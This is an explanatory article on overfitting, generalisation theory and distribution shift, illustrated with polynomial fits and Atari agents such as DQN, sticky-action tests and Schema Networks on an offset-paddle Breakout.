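# Overfitting and failure to transfer: why mastery of a task can break when the task changes slightly

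## What overfitting is and how it differs from failure under changed conditions

In statistics and machine learning, overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold for new cases. Many people use the word more broadly, for any case in which a system does well in training and badly afterwards. One example is an agent for the Atari game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained the agent on the standard game and then raised the paddle by a few pixels. Without further training, a version that used only the screen image averaged 0.6 points a game.

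Raising the paddle changed the conditions of the game, so this agent's failure does not show that it had overfitted to Breakout. A system can handle any number of new games under the old conditions and still fail when the conditions change.

### Training error and expected error

In supervised learning, the simplest setting, each training example pairs an input x with a correct output y, such as a photograph and the name of the object in it. The training distribution is the range of situations the examples came from, along with how often each occurs. A loss function measures the size of each mistake, for example as the squared difference between the predicted and true values.

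Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, define two averages of this loss. For a predictor f and n training examples, the training error, or empirical risk, is the average over those examples:

R_S(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected error, or risk, is the average over everything the distribution could produce:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here E stands for the average over new pairs (X, Y), each weighted by how often it occurs. A developer can compute the training error exactly but can only estimate the expected error, because nobody has access to the whole distribution.

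The generalisation gap is expected error minus training error, R(f) − R_S(f). Expected error therefore equals training error plus the gap, an identity that Hardt and Recht call "tautological, yet important". When training error is close to zero, expected error is nearly equal to the gap. When results are reported as scores instead of errors, the gap is the score on training cases minus the score on new ones.

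Training error is a biased estimate of a model's error on other data because the model was fitted to the same sample used to measure it, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that poor performance on the training data reveals a model too simple for its task, whereas an overfitted model performs very well on that data. The standard practice is therefore to keep some examples out of training, called the holdout set or test set, and measure the model's performance on them afterwards.

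A small gap between training and test scores doesn't by itself make a model good. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a model that guesses at random has a gap of zero because it does equally badly on both. They recommend always reporting the test score alongside the gap.

### Four points, a line and a cubic

Textbooks usually illustrate overfitting with polynomials. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) fits them to noisy points from a sine wave. As the model grows more complex, the training error keeps falling, while the error on new cases falls at first and then rises.

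Suppose the true rule is y = x, and the measurements are (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,4). The last one is off by 1 because of noise. The cubic y = x + x(x−1)(x−2)/6 passes through all four points. The straight line with the smallest squared error, y = 1.3x − 0.2, misses all of them.

At x = 1.5, where the true value is 1.5, the cubic that fits the data perfectly gives 1.44 and the line gives 1.75, so the cubic is closer. At x = 5, where the true value is 5, the cubic gives 15 and the line gives 6.3. The table gives the mean squared error of each fit's predictions against the true rule, assuming new values of x are equally likely across each range.

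| Model | Training error | New x from 0 to 3 | New x from 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.075 | 0.13 | 1.39 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0.076 | 92 |

A perfect fit can do well inside the training range and very badly just outside it. The result in the third column can't be predicted from the first two.

The cubic does well between 0 and 3 partly by luck. The bad measurement is at the end of the range, where the curve can bend up to meet it without changing much elsewhere. If the same error of 1 is at the third point instead, so that the data are (0,0), (1,1), (2,3) and (3,3), the cubic through the points has a mean squared error of 0.39 for new x between 0 and 3, against 0.07 for the new best line. The cubic now fails on new cases from the same range as its data, which is overfitting in the ordinary statistical sense.

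*What is overfitting?* (2021) separates two concepts of overfitting that the literature tends to mix. Under the first, a model is overfitted if its training error is very different from its error on new data. Under the second, it is overfitted if a simpler model would do better on new data. The two concepts give different results for the original four points. Within the range, the gap between the two errors is 0.076 for the cubic and 0.055 for the line, so the cubic is more overfitted by the first concept. But the simpler line does worse on new cases in that range, so the cubic is not overfitted by the second.

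Overfitting is also distinct from fitting the training data exactly. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, objects to treating the two as synonyms and prefers an older measure of overfitting, the excess of prediction error over training error. The distinction matters in practice because large neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well. In some cases, their error on new data falls a second time as the networks get larger, a pattern known as double descent.

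### When the conditions change

The last column of the table shows distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it now encounters. Such shifts are common. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the examples of film tastes that change with age, slang that comes and goes, and seasonal interest in winter boots.

Changes in conditions also differ in kind. *Contextures* (2025), a work on how networks learn representations of data, describes two shifts in which the inputs change while the true rule stays fixed. In a subpopulation shift, the new cases all lie within the old range but in a different mix. In domain generalisation, some of them lie outside it. If the cubic fitted to the original four points faces a subpopulation shift in which all new inputs fall between 2 and 3, its error rises only from 0.076 to 0.22. If the inputs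 run from 3 to 6 instead, its error rises to 92.

Sometimes the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, which a data-mining lecture at Carnegie Mellon University lists as a cause of failure separate from overfitting. If y = x became y = 2x overnight, even a model that had learned the old rule exactly would be wrong, though it had not overfit. Raising the paddle is a milder change, since the ball still bounces and the bricks still score.

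*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) measures the size of a shift in two ways. One is the rise in a particular model's expected error from the old distribution to the new. (The paper also calls this rise the "generalization gap," a second and potentially confusing use of the term.) The other is a distance between the two distributions, which doesn't depend on any model. The same move from 0–3 to 3–6 adds about 1.3 to the line's error and 92 to the cubic's, so the distance alone does not determine how much a model's error will rise, and a change that looks trivial to a person can be ruinous for one model and harmless for another.

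### Agents, policies and zero-shot transfer

In research on games and robots, an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. At each step it receives an observation (in Breakout, the picture on the screen), takes an action such as moving the paddle left, and gets a reward, a number that in most games is based on the score. The policy, written π(a|s), is the learned rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. It gives the probability of action a in state s. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward over a game.

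In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. The network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. As the agent plays, the training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make actions that led to high reward more probable. Nobody writes the rules of Breakout into the network. Its actions come to depend on certain features of the screen because that dependence led to high reward in the games it played.

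An altered task is the training task with one known change, where a person would still recognise the rules or the goal as the same. Zero-shot transfer means doing an altered task with no further training on it. Kirk and colleagues also rule out collecting data from the new environment beforehand.

This test could be criticised as too strict, because developers can often train a little more on the new conditions, and *Contextures* notes that they rarely use a model on a completely new distribution without doing so. Kirk and colleagues accept that extra training will often be possible, but they defend the strict test because current methods need too many trials, or too dangerous ones, to start learning on the spot. A policy that will keep learning in a car or a hospital still has to be reasonably good when it is first deployed.

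### Three failures under one name

IEEE's *Overfitting* uses the term only for poor results on new data from the same distribution as the training data. The lecture slides of the University of Washington's *Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021) also count distribution shift as a form of overfitting. Both usages are common, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one failure for evidence of the other.

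A holdout set detects failure on new cases of the same kind, as long as it isn't also used to choose the model. Developers who try many models against one test set and keep the best are in effect fitting to that set, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting. *train test split* (2025), a blog post, simulates this with 400 training points, 100 test points and 24 settings of one learning method. In the first run, the winning model scored 93% on the test set and 91% on 10,000 new points. Over 600 repetitions, the winner's test score was on average 1.5 percentage points higher than its true accuracy. The effect is modest, and a test set of only 100 points exaggerates it.

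A model can pass that check and still fail under a shift. The cleanest demonstration involves no deliberate change at all. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original recipe as closely as they could: pictures from the same website and a similar period, with paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models, and the best one went from 83% to 72%. They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ into three terms, where D and D′ are the distributions behind the two sets:

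L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The last term is chance in the choice of new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, it amounts to about one percentage point, far too little to explain the drop in accuracy. The first term is adaptive overfitting, which results from years of tuning on the same test set. The newest models should have lost the most accuracy from this, since they came after the most tuning, but the ranking of models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old set corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. That leaves the middle term, a shift between two sets of pictures that were supposed to be alike.

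The argument is partly one of elimination, but it also has direct support. The Washington slides report that accuracy was higher when the team chose pictures that more of the workers had recognised as showing the named object. Accuracy was 12 percentage points below the original when the average recognition rate was 73%, and 2 points above it when the rate was 93%. An earlier study of smaller pictures, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found a drop in accuracy without signs of adaptive overfitting.

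How far this generalises is disputed. *train test split* quotes Recht's conclusion that performance on new data is "not predictable from benchmarking", but argues that this goes too far, because a test set that closely mirrors the conditions of use, with regular fresh data, often predicts performance very well. The two views are compatible if the shifts are small and the developers know about them in advance. An agent that meets a raised paddle without warning has had neither a closely matched test set nor fresh data.

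The remaining failure is in how agents are tested. Supervised learning has long kept training and test examples apart, but much of reinforcement learning did not. According to Kirk and colleagues, research on popular benchmarks such as the Atari games and MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies, evaluated each policy in exactly the environment where it had trained. This makes the generalisation gap zero by construction. In a game that always unfolds in the same way, an agent that knows only one winning sequence of moves and an agent that can play from any position would get the same score and the same zero gap. A high score under these conditions is evidence of skill at that one task, but it does not show whether the agent would succeed or fail elsewhere.

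Kirk and colleagues have a notation that helps to place the Breakout agent. A context c fixes everything that distinguishes one version of a task from another, such as the layout of a level. For a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, the gap for a policy π is

gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

where R is the expected return, averaged over the contexts in the set. If the population of interest is Breakout with its standard layout, the raised paddle lies outside it, and the agent failed under a shift. If the population is every layout that a person would call Breakout, the agent trained on a sample of one and overfitted to it, much as a curve overfits to a handful of points. The score is the same on either description.

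The more important difference is which additional training data could help. Many more noisy measurements between 0 and 3 would eventually correct the cubic's predictions even at x = 5, because y = x is a cubic with three of its four coefficients at zero, and enough data would bring the fitted coefficients close to those of y = x. But any number of additional standard games might not help a neural network that trains on one layout of Breakout, because a policy that works only at the usual paddle height can earn exactly the same reward in those games as a policy that works at any height.

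## How the theory of overfitting changed, 1970s to 2020

In the four-point example, the cubic did well or badly depending on which measurement happened to be off. Statisticians handle this kind of luck by averaging over all the training samples a learner could have received. For squared loss, the average error at an input x then splits into parts. This is the bias-variance decomposition:

E[(f_S(x) − Y)²] = (E[f_S(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f_S(x) − E[f_S(x)])²] + σ²

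Here f is the true rule, f_S is the model fitted to sample S, and σ² is the variance of the noise in Y, which no model can remove. The squared bias, (E[f_S(x)] − f(x))², measures how far the average fit is from the true rule. The variance, E[(f_S(x) − E[f_S(x)])²], measures how much the fit varies from one sample to another. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) brought this analysis to neural networks, with experiments on handwritten numerals.

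Suppose again that the true rule is y = x and the measurements are at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, but each now has independent noise of variance 1. The table gives averages over all such samples, for new x between 0 and 3, leaving out σ².

| Model | Training error | Squared bias | Variance | Error against the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Line | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
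| Quadratic | 0.25 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last column has the U shape usual for polynomial fits. The constant underfits, meaning it is too simple to follow the rule. The cubic has no bias, but it follows the noise so closely that on average it does more than twice as badly as the line.

### Capacity

A developer can't compute bias or variance without knowing the true rule. In 1971 the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a guarantee that doesn't require this knowledge. Because a learning algorithm picks its model after seeing the data, the guarantee has to cover every model h in the class H that the algorithm could have chosen. With probability at least 1 − δ,

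|R_S(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H

This property is called uniform convergence. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a hypothesis class has it for every data distribution if and only if the capacity of the class is finite.

For yes-or-no classification, the measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of a shopper who plots mangoes by colour and softness and separates the good from the bad with a straight line. For three mangoes that don't lie in a row, some line fits any combination of good and bad. For any four mangoes, there is at least one combination that no line fits, so the VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is 3. Counting parameters can't replace this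 measure, because the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

Low capacity guarantees only a small gap, and every model in a small class may be bad. Vapnik's solution, structural risk minimisation, starts from a series of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, of increasing capacity, and chooses the model that minimises

R_S(h) + ε_i

where H_i is the first class that contains h, and ε_i is the bound on the gap for that class. A more flexible model has to earn its place by fitting the data better.

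### Regularisation, early stopping and held-out data

Developers seldom compute ε_i, because the bounds are loose and the capacity of a neural network is hard to determine. Instead, they use simpler methods with a similar aim, called regularisation. Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss, which in effect confines the weights to a ball around zero. Dropout switches off random units during training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped photographs. Researchers later tried the same techniques on game-playing agents.

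Early stopping limits the training time instead. The developer checks the error on held-out examples during training and stops when the error no longer falls. The weights move in small steps, so a short run can reach fewer functions than a long one. Stopping early therefore also reduces the capacity that the network uses.

Held-out data fit the theory too. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that a validation set can make any class effectively small. Training may have searched through millions of functions, but the held-out examples only have to judge the k finished candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every candidate on n held-out examples is within

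√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. For 24 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1.9 percentage points. With only 100 examples it is 19 points, whereas in the simulation of that size described earlier the winner's score was only 1.5 points too high on average. Bounds of this kind hold for the worst possible distribution, and ordinary data are usually kinder.

### Networks that fit random labels

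By the 2010s, successful image networks had more weights than training examples, yet they predicted well on new images. One could still defend the classical account by arguing that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can represent. The effective capacity would then be low, and the theory would apply.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this defence in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the labels on all 50,000 training images with random ones. They then trained standard networks with the same settings as before. Nothing in the pictures could now predict the labels, so a network could succeed only by memorising particular training cases.

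A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on random labels and 9.78% accuracy on the test set, about chance level for ten classes. With the true labels and no regularisation, it reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on the true ones. Networks also learned the labels of pictures made of random noise.

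This undercuts any explanation based on capacity alone. The network, its size and the training method were the same in both runs, so any bound on the gap computed only from these must be at least 90 percentage points, the gap under random labels. Such a bound can't explain why the gap was only 14 points under true labels. Rademacher complexity, another standard measure of capacity, has the same problem because it measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and for these networks it is close to its maximum.

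The explanation still fails when regularisation is taken into account. The same network scored 89.05% on the test with image cropping and weight decay switched on, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. Several of the networks fitted random labels even with regularisation on, although AlexNet, an older design, could not with weight decay. The theorems remain true. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but a model can generalise without such a guarantee.

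### Double descent

The classical U-shaped curve was the next idea to need revision. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past where textbooks stop. In one experiment, they classified handwritten digits using 10,000 training examples and a model that adds up N waves with fixed random frequencies. Training adjusts only the weight on each wave.

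While N was far below 10,000, training and test errors stayed close together, and adding waves lowered both. As N approached 10,000, the model had just enough freedom to match each training example, and it did so by putting large weights on waves that had little to do with the digits. Test error rose. At N = 10,000 the training error reached zero, and the model had no predictive ability at all. This point is the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. (The cubic through four points is at this threshold as well, since it has four coefficients and no other cubic passes through the same points.)

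With more than 10,000 waves, infinitely many combinations of weights fit the training data exactly. The procedure chose the one with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Test error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U-shaped curve. Larger models did better because their larger set of exact fits includes smoother ones. For a curve through ten points, Belkin and colleagues found that going from 40 random features to 4,000 cut the scaled norm from 695 to 159 and made the curve visibly smoother.

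Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same error curve in modern networks. They trained ResNet18 image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels made wrong. Test error peaked at the widths that could only just fit the data. They defined effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples on which a training procedure gets close to zero error. Longer training increases this number, so a large network can pass the threshold where it only just fits the data during a single run, and its test error can fall, rise and fall again. Early stopping helps mainly the networks that end training near that threshold.

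More data can even worsen test results, because a larger training set moves the threshold to larger models. Some translation models did worse on the test set when trained on 4.5 times as many sentences.

Earlier researchers had seen parts of this pattern; *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work from 1989 on. The pattern's practical importance is open to doubt. Without wrong labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, though a peak remained on the harder CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers no longer expect the effect when training uses early stopping, and that it generally doesn't appear when language models are scaled up. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion parameters, more than many networks of the time had, and that the classical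 U was the better guide in such cases. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, leaves open why training leads deep networks to good exact fits.

### Benign overfitting

A model that fits wrong labels exactly has absorbed their errors, and those errors must go somewhere. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out where they go in a simple case: a linear model with more weights than examples, fitted exactly and with the smallest norm. Up to constant factors, the noise adds this much to the expected error:

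σ² · ( k/n + n/R )

In this formula, n is the number of examples, k is the number of important directions, in which the inputs vary a lot, and R is the effective number of remaining directions. R = (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ is the variance of the inputs along each remaining direction. When these variances are all equal, R is the number of remaining directions. With n = 1,000, k = 10 and R = 100,000, the bracket is 0.02 and the noise does almost no damage. Lowering R to 2,000 raises the bracket to 0.51. Separately, the fit avoids distorting the true signal if the sum of all the variances, scaled so that the largest is 1, is small compared with n.

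An exact fit is harmless when the model can spread the noise over very many unimportant directions. This result covers a narrow class of problems. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that even in linear regression, an exact fit is generally no longer harmless when the true relationship doesn't have the form the model assumes.

Whether the absorbed noise is harmless also depends on the new inputs. It has little effect on predictions when those inputs, like the training inputs, hardly vary in the unimportant directions. If inputs from another distribution varied widely in those directions, the noise would distort the same model's predictions.

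### Did the textbooks need rewriting?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that they did not. In his view, theorists had relied on the wrong part of the older theory. Capacity measures penalise a model for everything its class could have fitted, whereas other bounds, some of them decades old, depend on the model that training actually found. One of them starts from a prior P, which gives every possible model a weight before anyone sees the data. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

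R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

If the prior favours models with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the compressed model's size in bits. A developer can therefore train a network, compress it and calculate the bound from the file size.

The random-label experiment shows how this bound differs from a capacity bound. Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels and compresses to 1,000 bytes. With δ = 0.05, its expected error is then at most about 24%. Storing 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, so for a network that fits them the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Wilson cites an actual bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

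He also reproduces the puzzling behaviour with much simpler models. One is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so it uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. It fits simple data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls this preference for some solutions, without ruling any out, a soft inductive bias. Such a model can have low bias and low variance at once, so he considers "trade-off" a misnomer.

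Two replies appeared in 2026. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the bounds but deny that they complete the explanation. The classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, without assuming that the world is simple. The researchers know of no comparable theorem for a single model, whose simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The compression bounds are tight only if models that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the particular problem.

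In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, a learner working in arithmetic modulo 19 sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit, but they predict 0 and 9 for f(0). Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so class size gives no reason to prefer one over the other. More generally, a small class prevents overfitting but may underfit. Using a universal class with soft preferences prevents underfitting, but the learner may overfit if those preferences don't suit the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring programs that are short given all the information already available, though no computer can fully carry this out.

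The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as an explanation, and less about the mathematics. Wilson's bound can certify that a particular trained network generalizes, but it doesn't explain why real photographs allow such a compressible solution or why training finds it. He answers with evidence that real data and large networks both tend towards simple patterns, but this is an empirical finding and might not hold for other kinds of data.

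### When test cases come from somewhere else

All of these guarantees, old and new, assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what remains when they don't. They considered yes-or-no classifiers trained on a source distribution S and used on a target distribution T, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and given to a new user. For a class H of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

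ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4 √( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ

The terms have these meanings:

- ε_T(h) is the expected error under the new conditions, and ε_S(h) is the expected error under the old ones. A low training error and a small generalisation gap together make ε_S(h) small.
- d̂_HΔH estimates how differently the two distributions look to this class. For any two classifiers in H, take the share of cases on which they disagree under S and the share under T. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares over all pairs.
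- The square-root term covers the uncertainty in estimating that divergence from m′ unlabelled examples of each distribution. It shrinks as m′ grows.
- λ is the lowest combined error, on S and T together, that any single classifier in H achieves. If the correct answers have changed, so that no classifier does well on both, λ is large and training on S alone can't be expected to work.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target cases where the two disagree. Measuring that share on source cases instead of target cases changes it by at most half the divergence. On source cases, the share is at most the sum of the two classifiers' source errors.

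A one-dimensional example shows how the bound can become uninformative. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for every x above 4, and H contains all rules of the form "yes above some threshold". The training inputs lie between 0 and 3, and the new ones between 3 and 6. Every threshold from 3 upwards is perfect on the training data and on any number of new cases between 0 and 3, so its generalisation gap is zero. λ is also zero, since a threshold of 4 is right everywhere. But the thresholds 3 and 6 agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones, so the divergence is 2, its largest possible value, and the bound allows an error of 100%. A threshold of 6 would get two thirds of the new cases wrong, while a threshold of 4.1 would get about 3% wrong.

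A small generalisation gap therefore doesn't guarantee good performance once conditions change. It limits ε_S(h), but not the divergence or λ. The bound is only an upper limit, though, so a large value doesn't predict failure, since the learner with the threshold of 4.1 does well under the same bound. The outcome depends on which rule the training happened to produce, and scores under the old conditions can't reveal that because several rules do equally well there.

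Estimating the divergence also requires examples from the new conditions, though they don't need labels. The strict zero-shot test of Kirk and colleagues doesn't let developers collect these examples beforehand, so they can't use the bound to predict how much performance might suffer.

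## Atari agents and the moved paddle, 2013 to 2018

To test how an agent copes with changed conditions, researchers had to alter a game and measure how the agent performed. Most used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), introduced in 2013, lets software agents play dozens of these games, and it soon became the standard test for agents that learn from the screen.

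### One algorithm, a separate network for each game

DeepMind presented the first version of its deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The agent learned from raw pixels, used the same network design and settings for all seven games, and had the best results up to then in six of them. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues extended the test to 49 games in *Nature*. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN did better than earlier learning methods in 43 of them and played at over 75% of a professional player's level in more than half.

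For each possible action a in state s, the network estimates a value q(s, a), the future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training moves q(s, a) a little towards

R + γ · max q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Nothing in this rule refers to a particular game, and that was the sense in which DQN was general: one procedure could learn many games.

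DeepMind trained a new network for each game and scored it on that same game. A network trained for one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes.

The ALE's designers planned to test how well methods generalized across games. Developers were to choose their settings on a few games, then train and score agents on the rest. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that later researchers followed this rule inconsistently, and that some tuned their settings separately for each game. Even when followed, the rule tests only whether the settings work when an agent is fully trained on a new game, not whether a trained policy can handle a changed game.

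Some descriptions of DQN suggested that it could plan ahead. The Google post credits the agent with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". Its example is Breakout, where DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind. An agent that plans to dig a tunnel would do this, but so would one that has merely learned to send the ball to one spot, and standard games can't show which kind DQN is.

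### Memorised moves and sticky actions

An even simpler kind of agent could score well in the ALE. The original console had no source of randomness, and in almost all the games the same sequence of joystick moves from the start leads to the same outcome. An agent can therefore find a good sequence once and replay it without looking at the screen. Engineers call this open-loop control. A closed-loop policy chooses each action from what it currently observes.

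Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. All it does is keep a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried, follow the best one so far, and occasionally make a random move in search of a better one. With 50 million frames of play, it scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. They also cite a 2015 comparison, under a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

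Their remedy was to make the joystick slightly unreliable. At each frame the agent chooses an action a, but the game executes

A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, or A_{t−1} with probability ς

where A_{t−1} is the action executed in the previous frame. This is the sticky-actions rule, and the recommended value of ς is 0.25. The resulting delay is short, a third of a frame on average, and an agent that watches the screen can correct for it. For a memorised sequence it is fatal. If the sequence changes action 100 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

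The table gives average scores with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, standard | Brute, sticky | DQN, standard | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed but DQN's hardly changed. Across 60 games, Machado and colleagues saw lower DQN scores than in earlier publications only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. This is good evidence that DQN didn't get its scores by recalling a fixed sequence of moves. But the agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them. DQN can learn to react to the screen when it has to, but the table doesn't show how a network trained without the noise would have coped with it.

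Machado and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone. Agents that had evolved in deterministic games did better there than agents that had evolved with some randomness, but they did significantly worse once mild randomness was introduced.

Other safeguards were weaker. DeepMind's 2015 tests began each game with a random number of idle steps, and other researchers started agents from positions that human players had reached. In both cases the game is still deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still do well. Sticky actions became a common standard. For example, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses the 25% setting in all its experiments.

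However, sticky actions don't change the screen, the layout or the rules. An agent that passes this test has a policy that works across the many situations that arise in one version of one game. Machado and colleagues also gave researchers access to the original console's difficulty and mode switches, which change the games in ways their designers intended, but researchers can't use them to move one object without changing anything else.

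### Schema Networks and the offset paddle

Vicarious, a Californian AI company that Alphabet's robotics firm Intrinsic later acquired, wrote its own version of Breakout so that it could make such changes. Kansky and colleagues worked there, and the raised paddle was one of five variants they tested:

- In Offset Paddle, the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- Middle Wall adds a wall in the middle of the screen, and the player has to aim around it.
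- Random Target has one group of bricks, which disappears when the ball hits it and reappears somewhere else.
- Juggling has three balls and no bricks, and a perfect player never drops a ball.
- Half Negative Bricks puts bricks that cost a point on one side and bricks that earn a point on the other.

The conventional agent in the comparison was A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), then one of the leading methods. Many copies of the agent play at once and share what they learn. One network outputs both a policy and an estimate V(s) of the future reward from state s. If an action leads to more reward than V(s), training makes that action more probable in that state. The network thus learns which action suits which picture without having to predict what the ball will do.

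A Schema Network, the method Kansky and colleagues proposed, learns to predict the game and then plans. Its input is a list of entities, each with yes-or-no attributes. In these experiments every pixel of every object was an entity, and the attributes recorded its position and which part of a brick, paddle, wall or ball it belonged to. A schema is a small rule about cause and effect. One might predict that the paddle will move left if the player presses "left" and the space to its left is empty. Formally, a schema φ is active when all its preconditions hold:

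φ = AND(precondition 1, …, precondition H, action)

The action is optional. Several causes can have the same effect, so the network predicts that an attribute will be on in the next frame if any of the relevant schemas is active, or if the attribute is on now and no schema predicts a change:

next value = OR(φ₁, …, φ_Q, Λ)

Here Λ stands for staying the same.

To learn the schemas, the program takes each entity at each moment, together with its neighbours within a fixed radius, and looks for rules that predict the entity's next state. It minimises

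(share of wrong predictions) + C · (number of preconditions in all the schemas)

where C sets how heavily complexity counts. This is a penalty of the same kind as in structural risk minimisation. An exact solution is out of reach for all but tiny games, so the program adds one schema at a time. Each new schema must produce no false alarms on the training data and must explain cases that earlier ones missed.

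To plan, the network first runs its rules forward to find which rewards might be reachable. It picks the earliest positive reward and works backwards to find a sequence of actions that would produce it. It then searches for a version of the plan that avoids as many penalties as possible.

The learned schemas are templates that the network applies everywhere on the screen. They describe how a ball behaves next to a piece of paddle at any height. Raising the paddle therefore changes the plan but none of the rules the plan relies on. The designers built in this independence from position, so the network did not have to learn it from data.

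The table gives the average score per game and the spread that Kansky and colleagues report. None of the agents trained on the variant.

| Variant | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Breakout | not reported | not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset Paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle Wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
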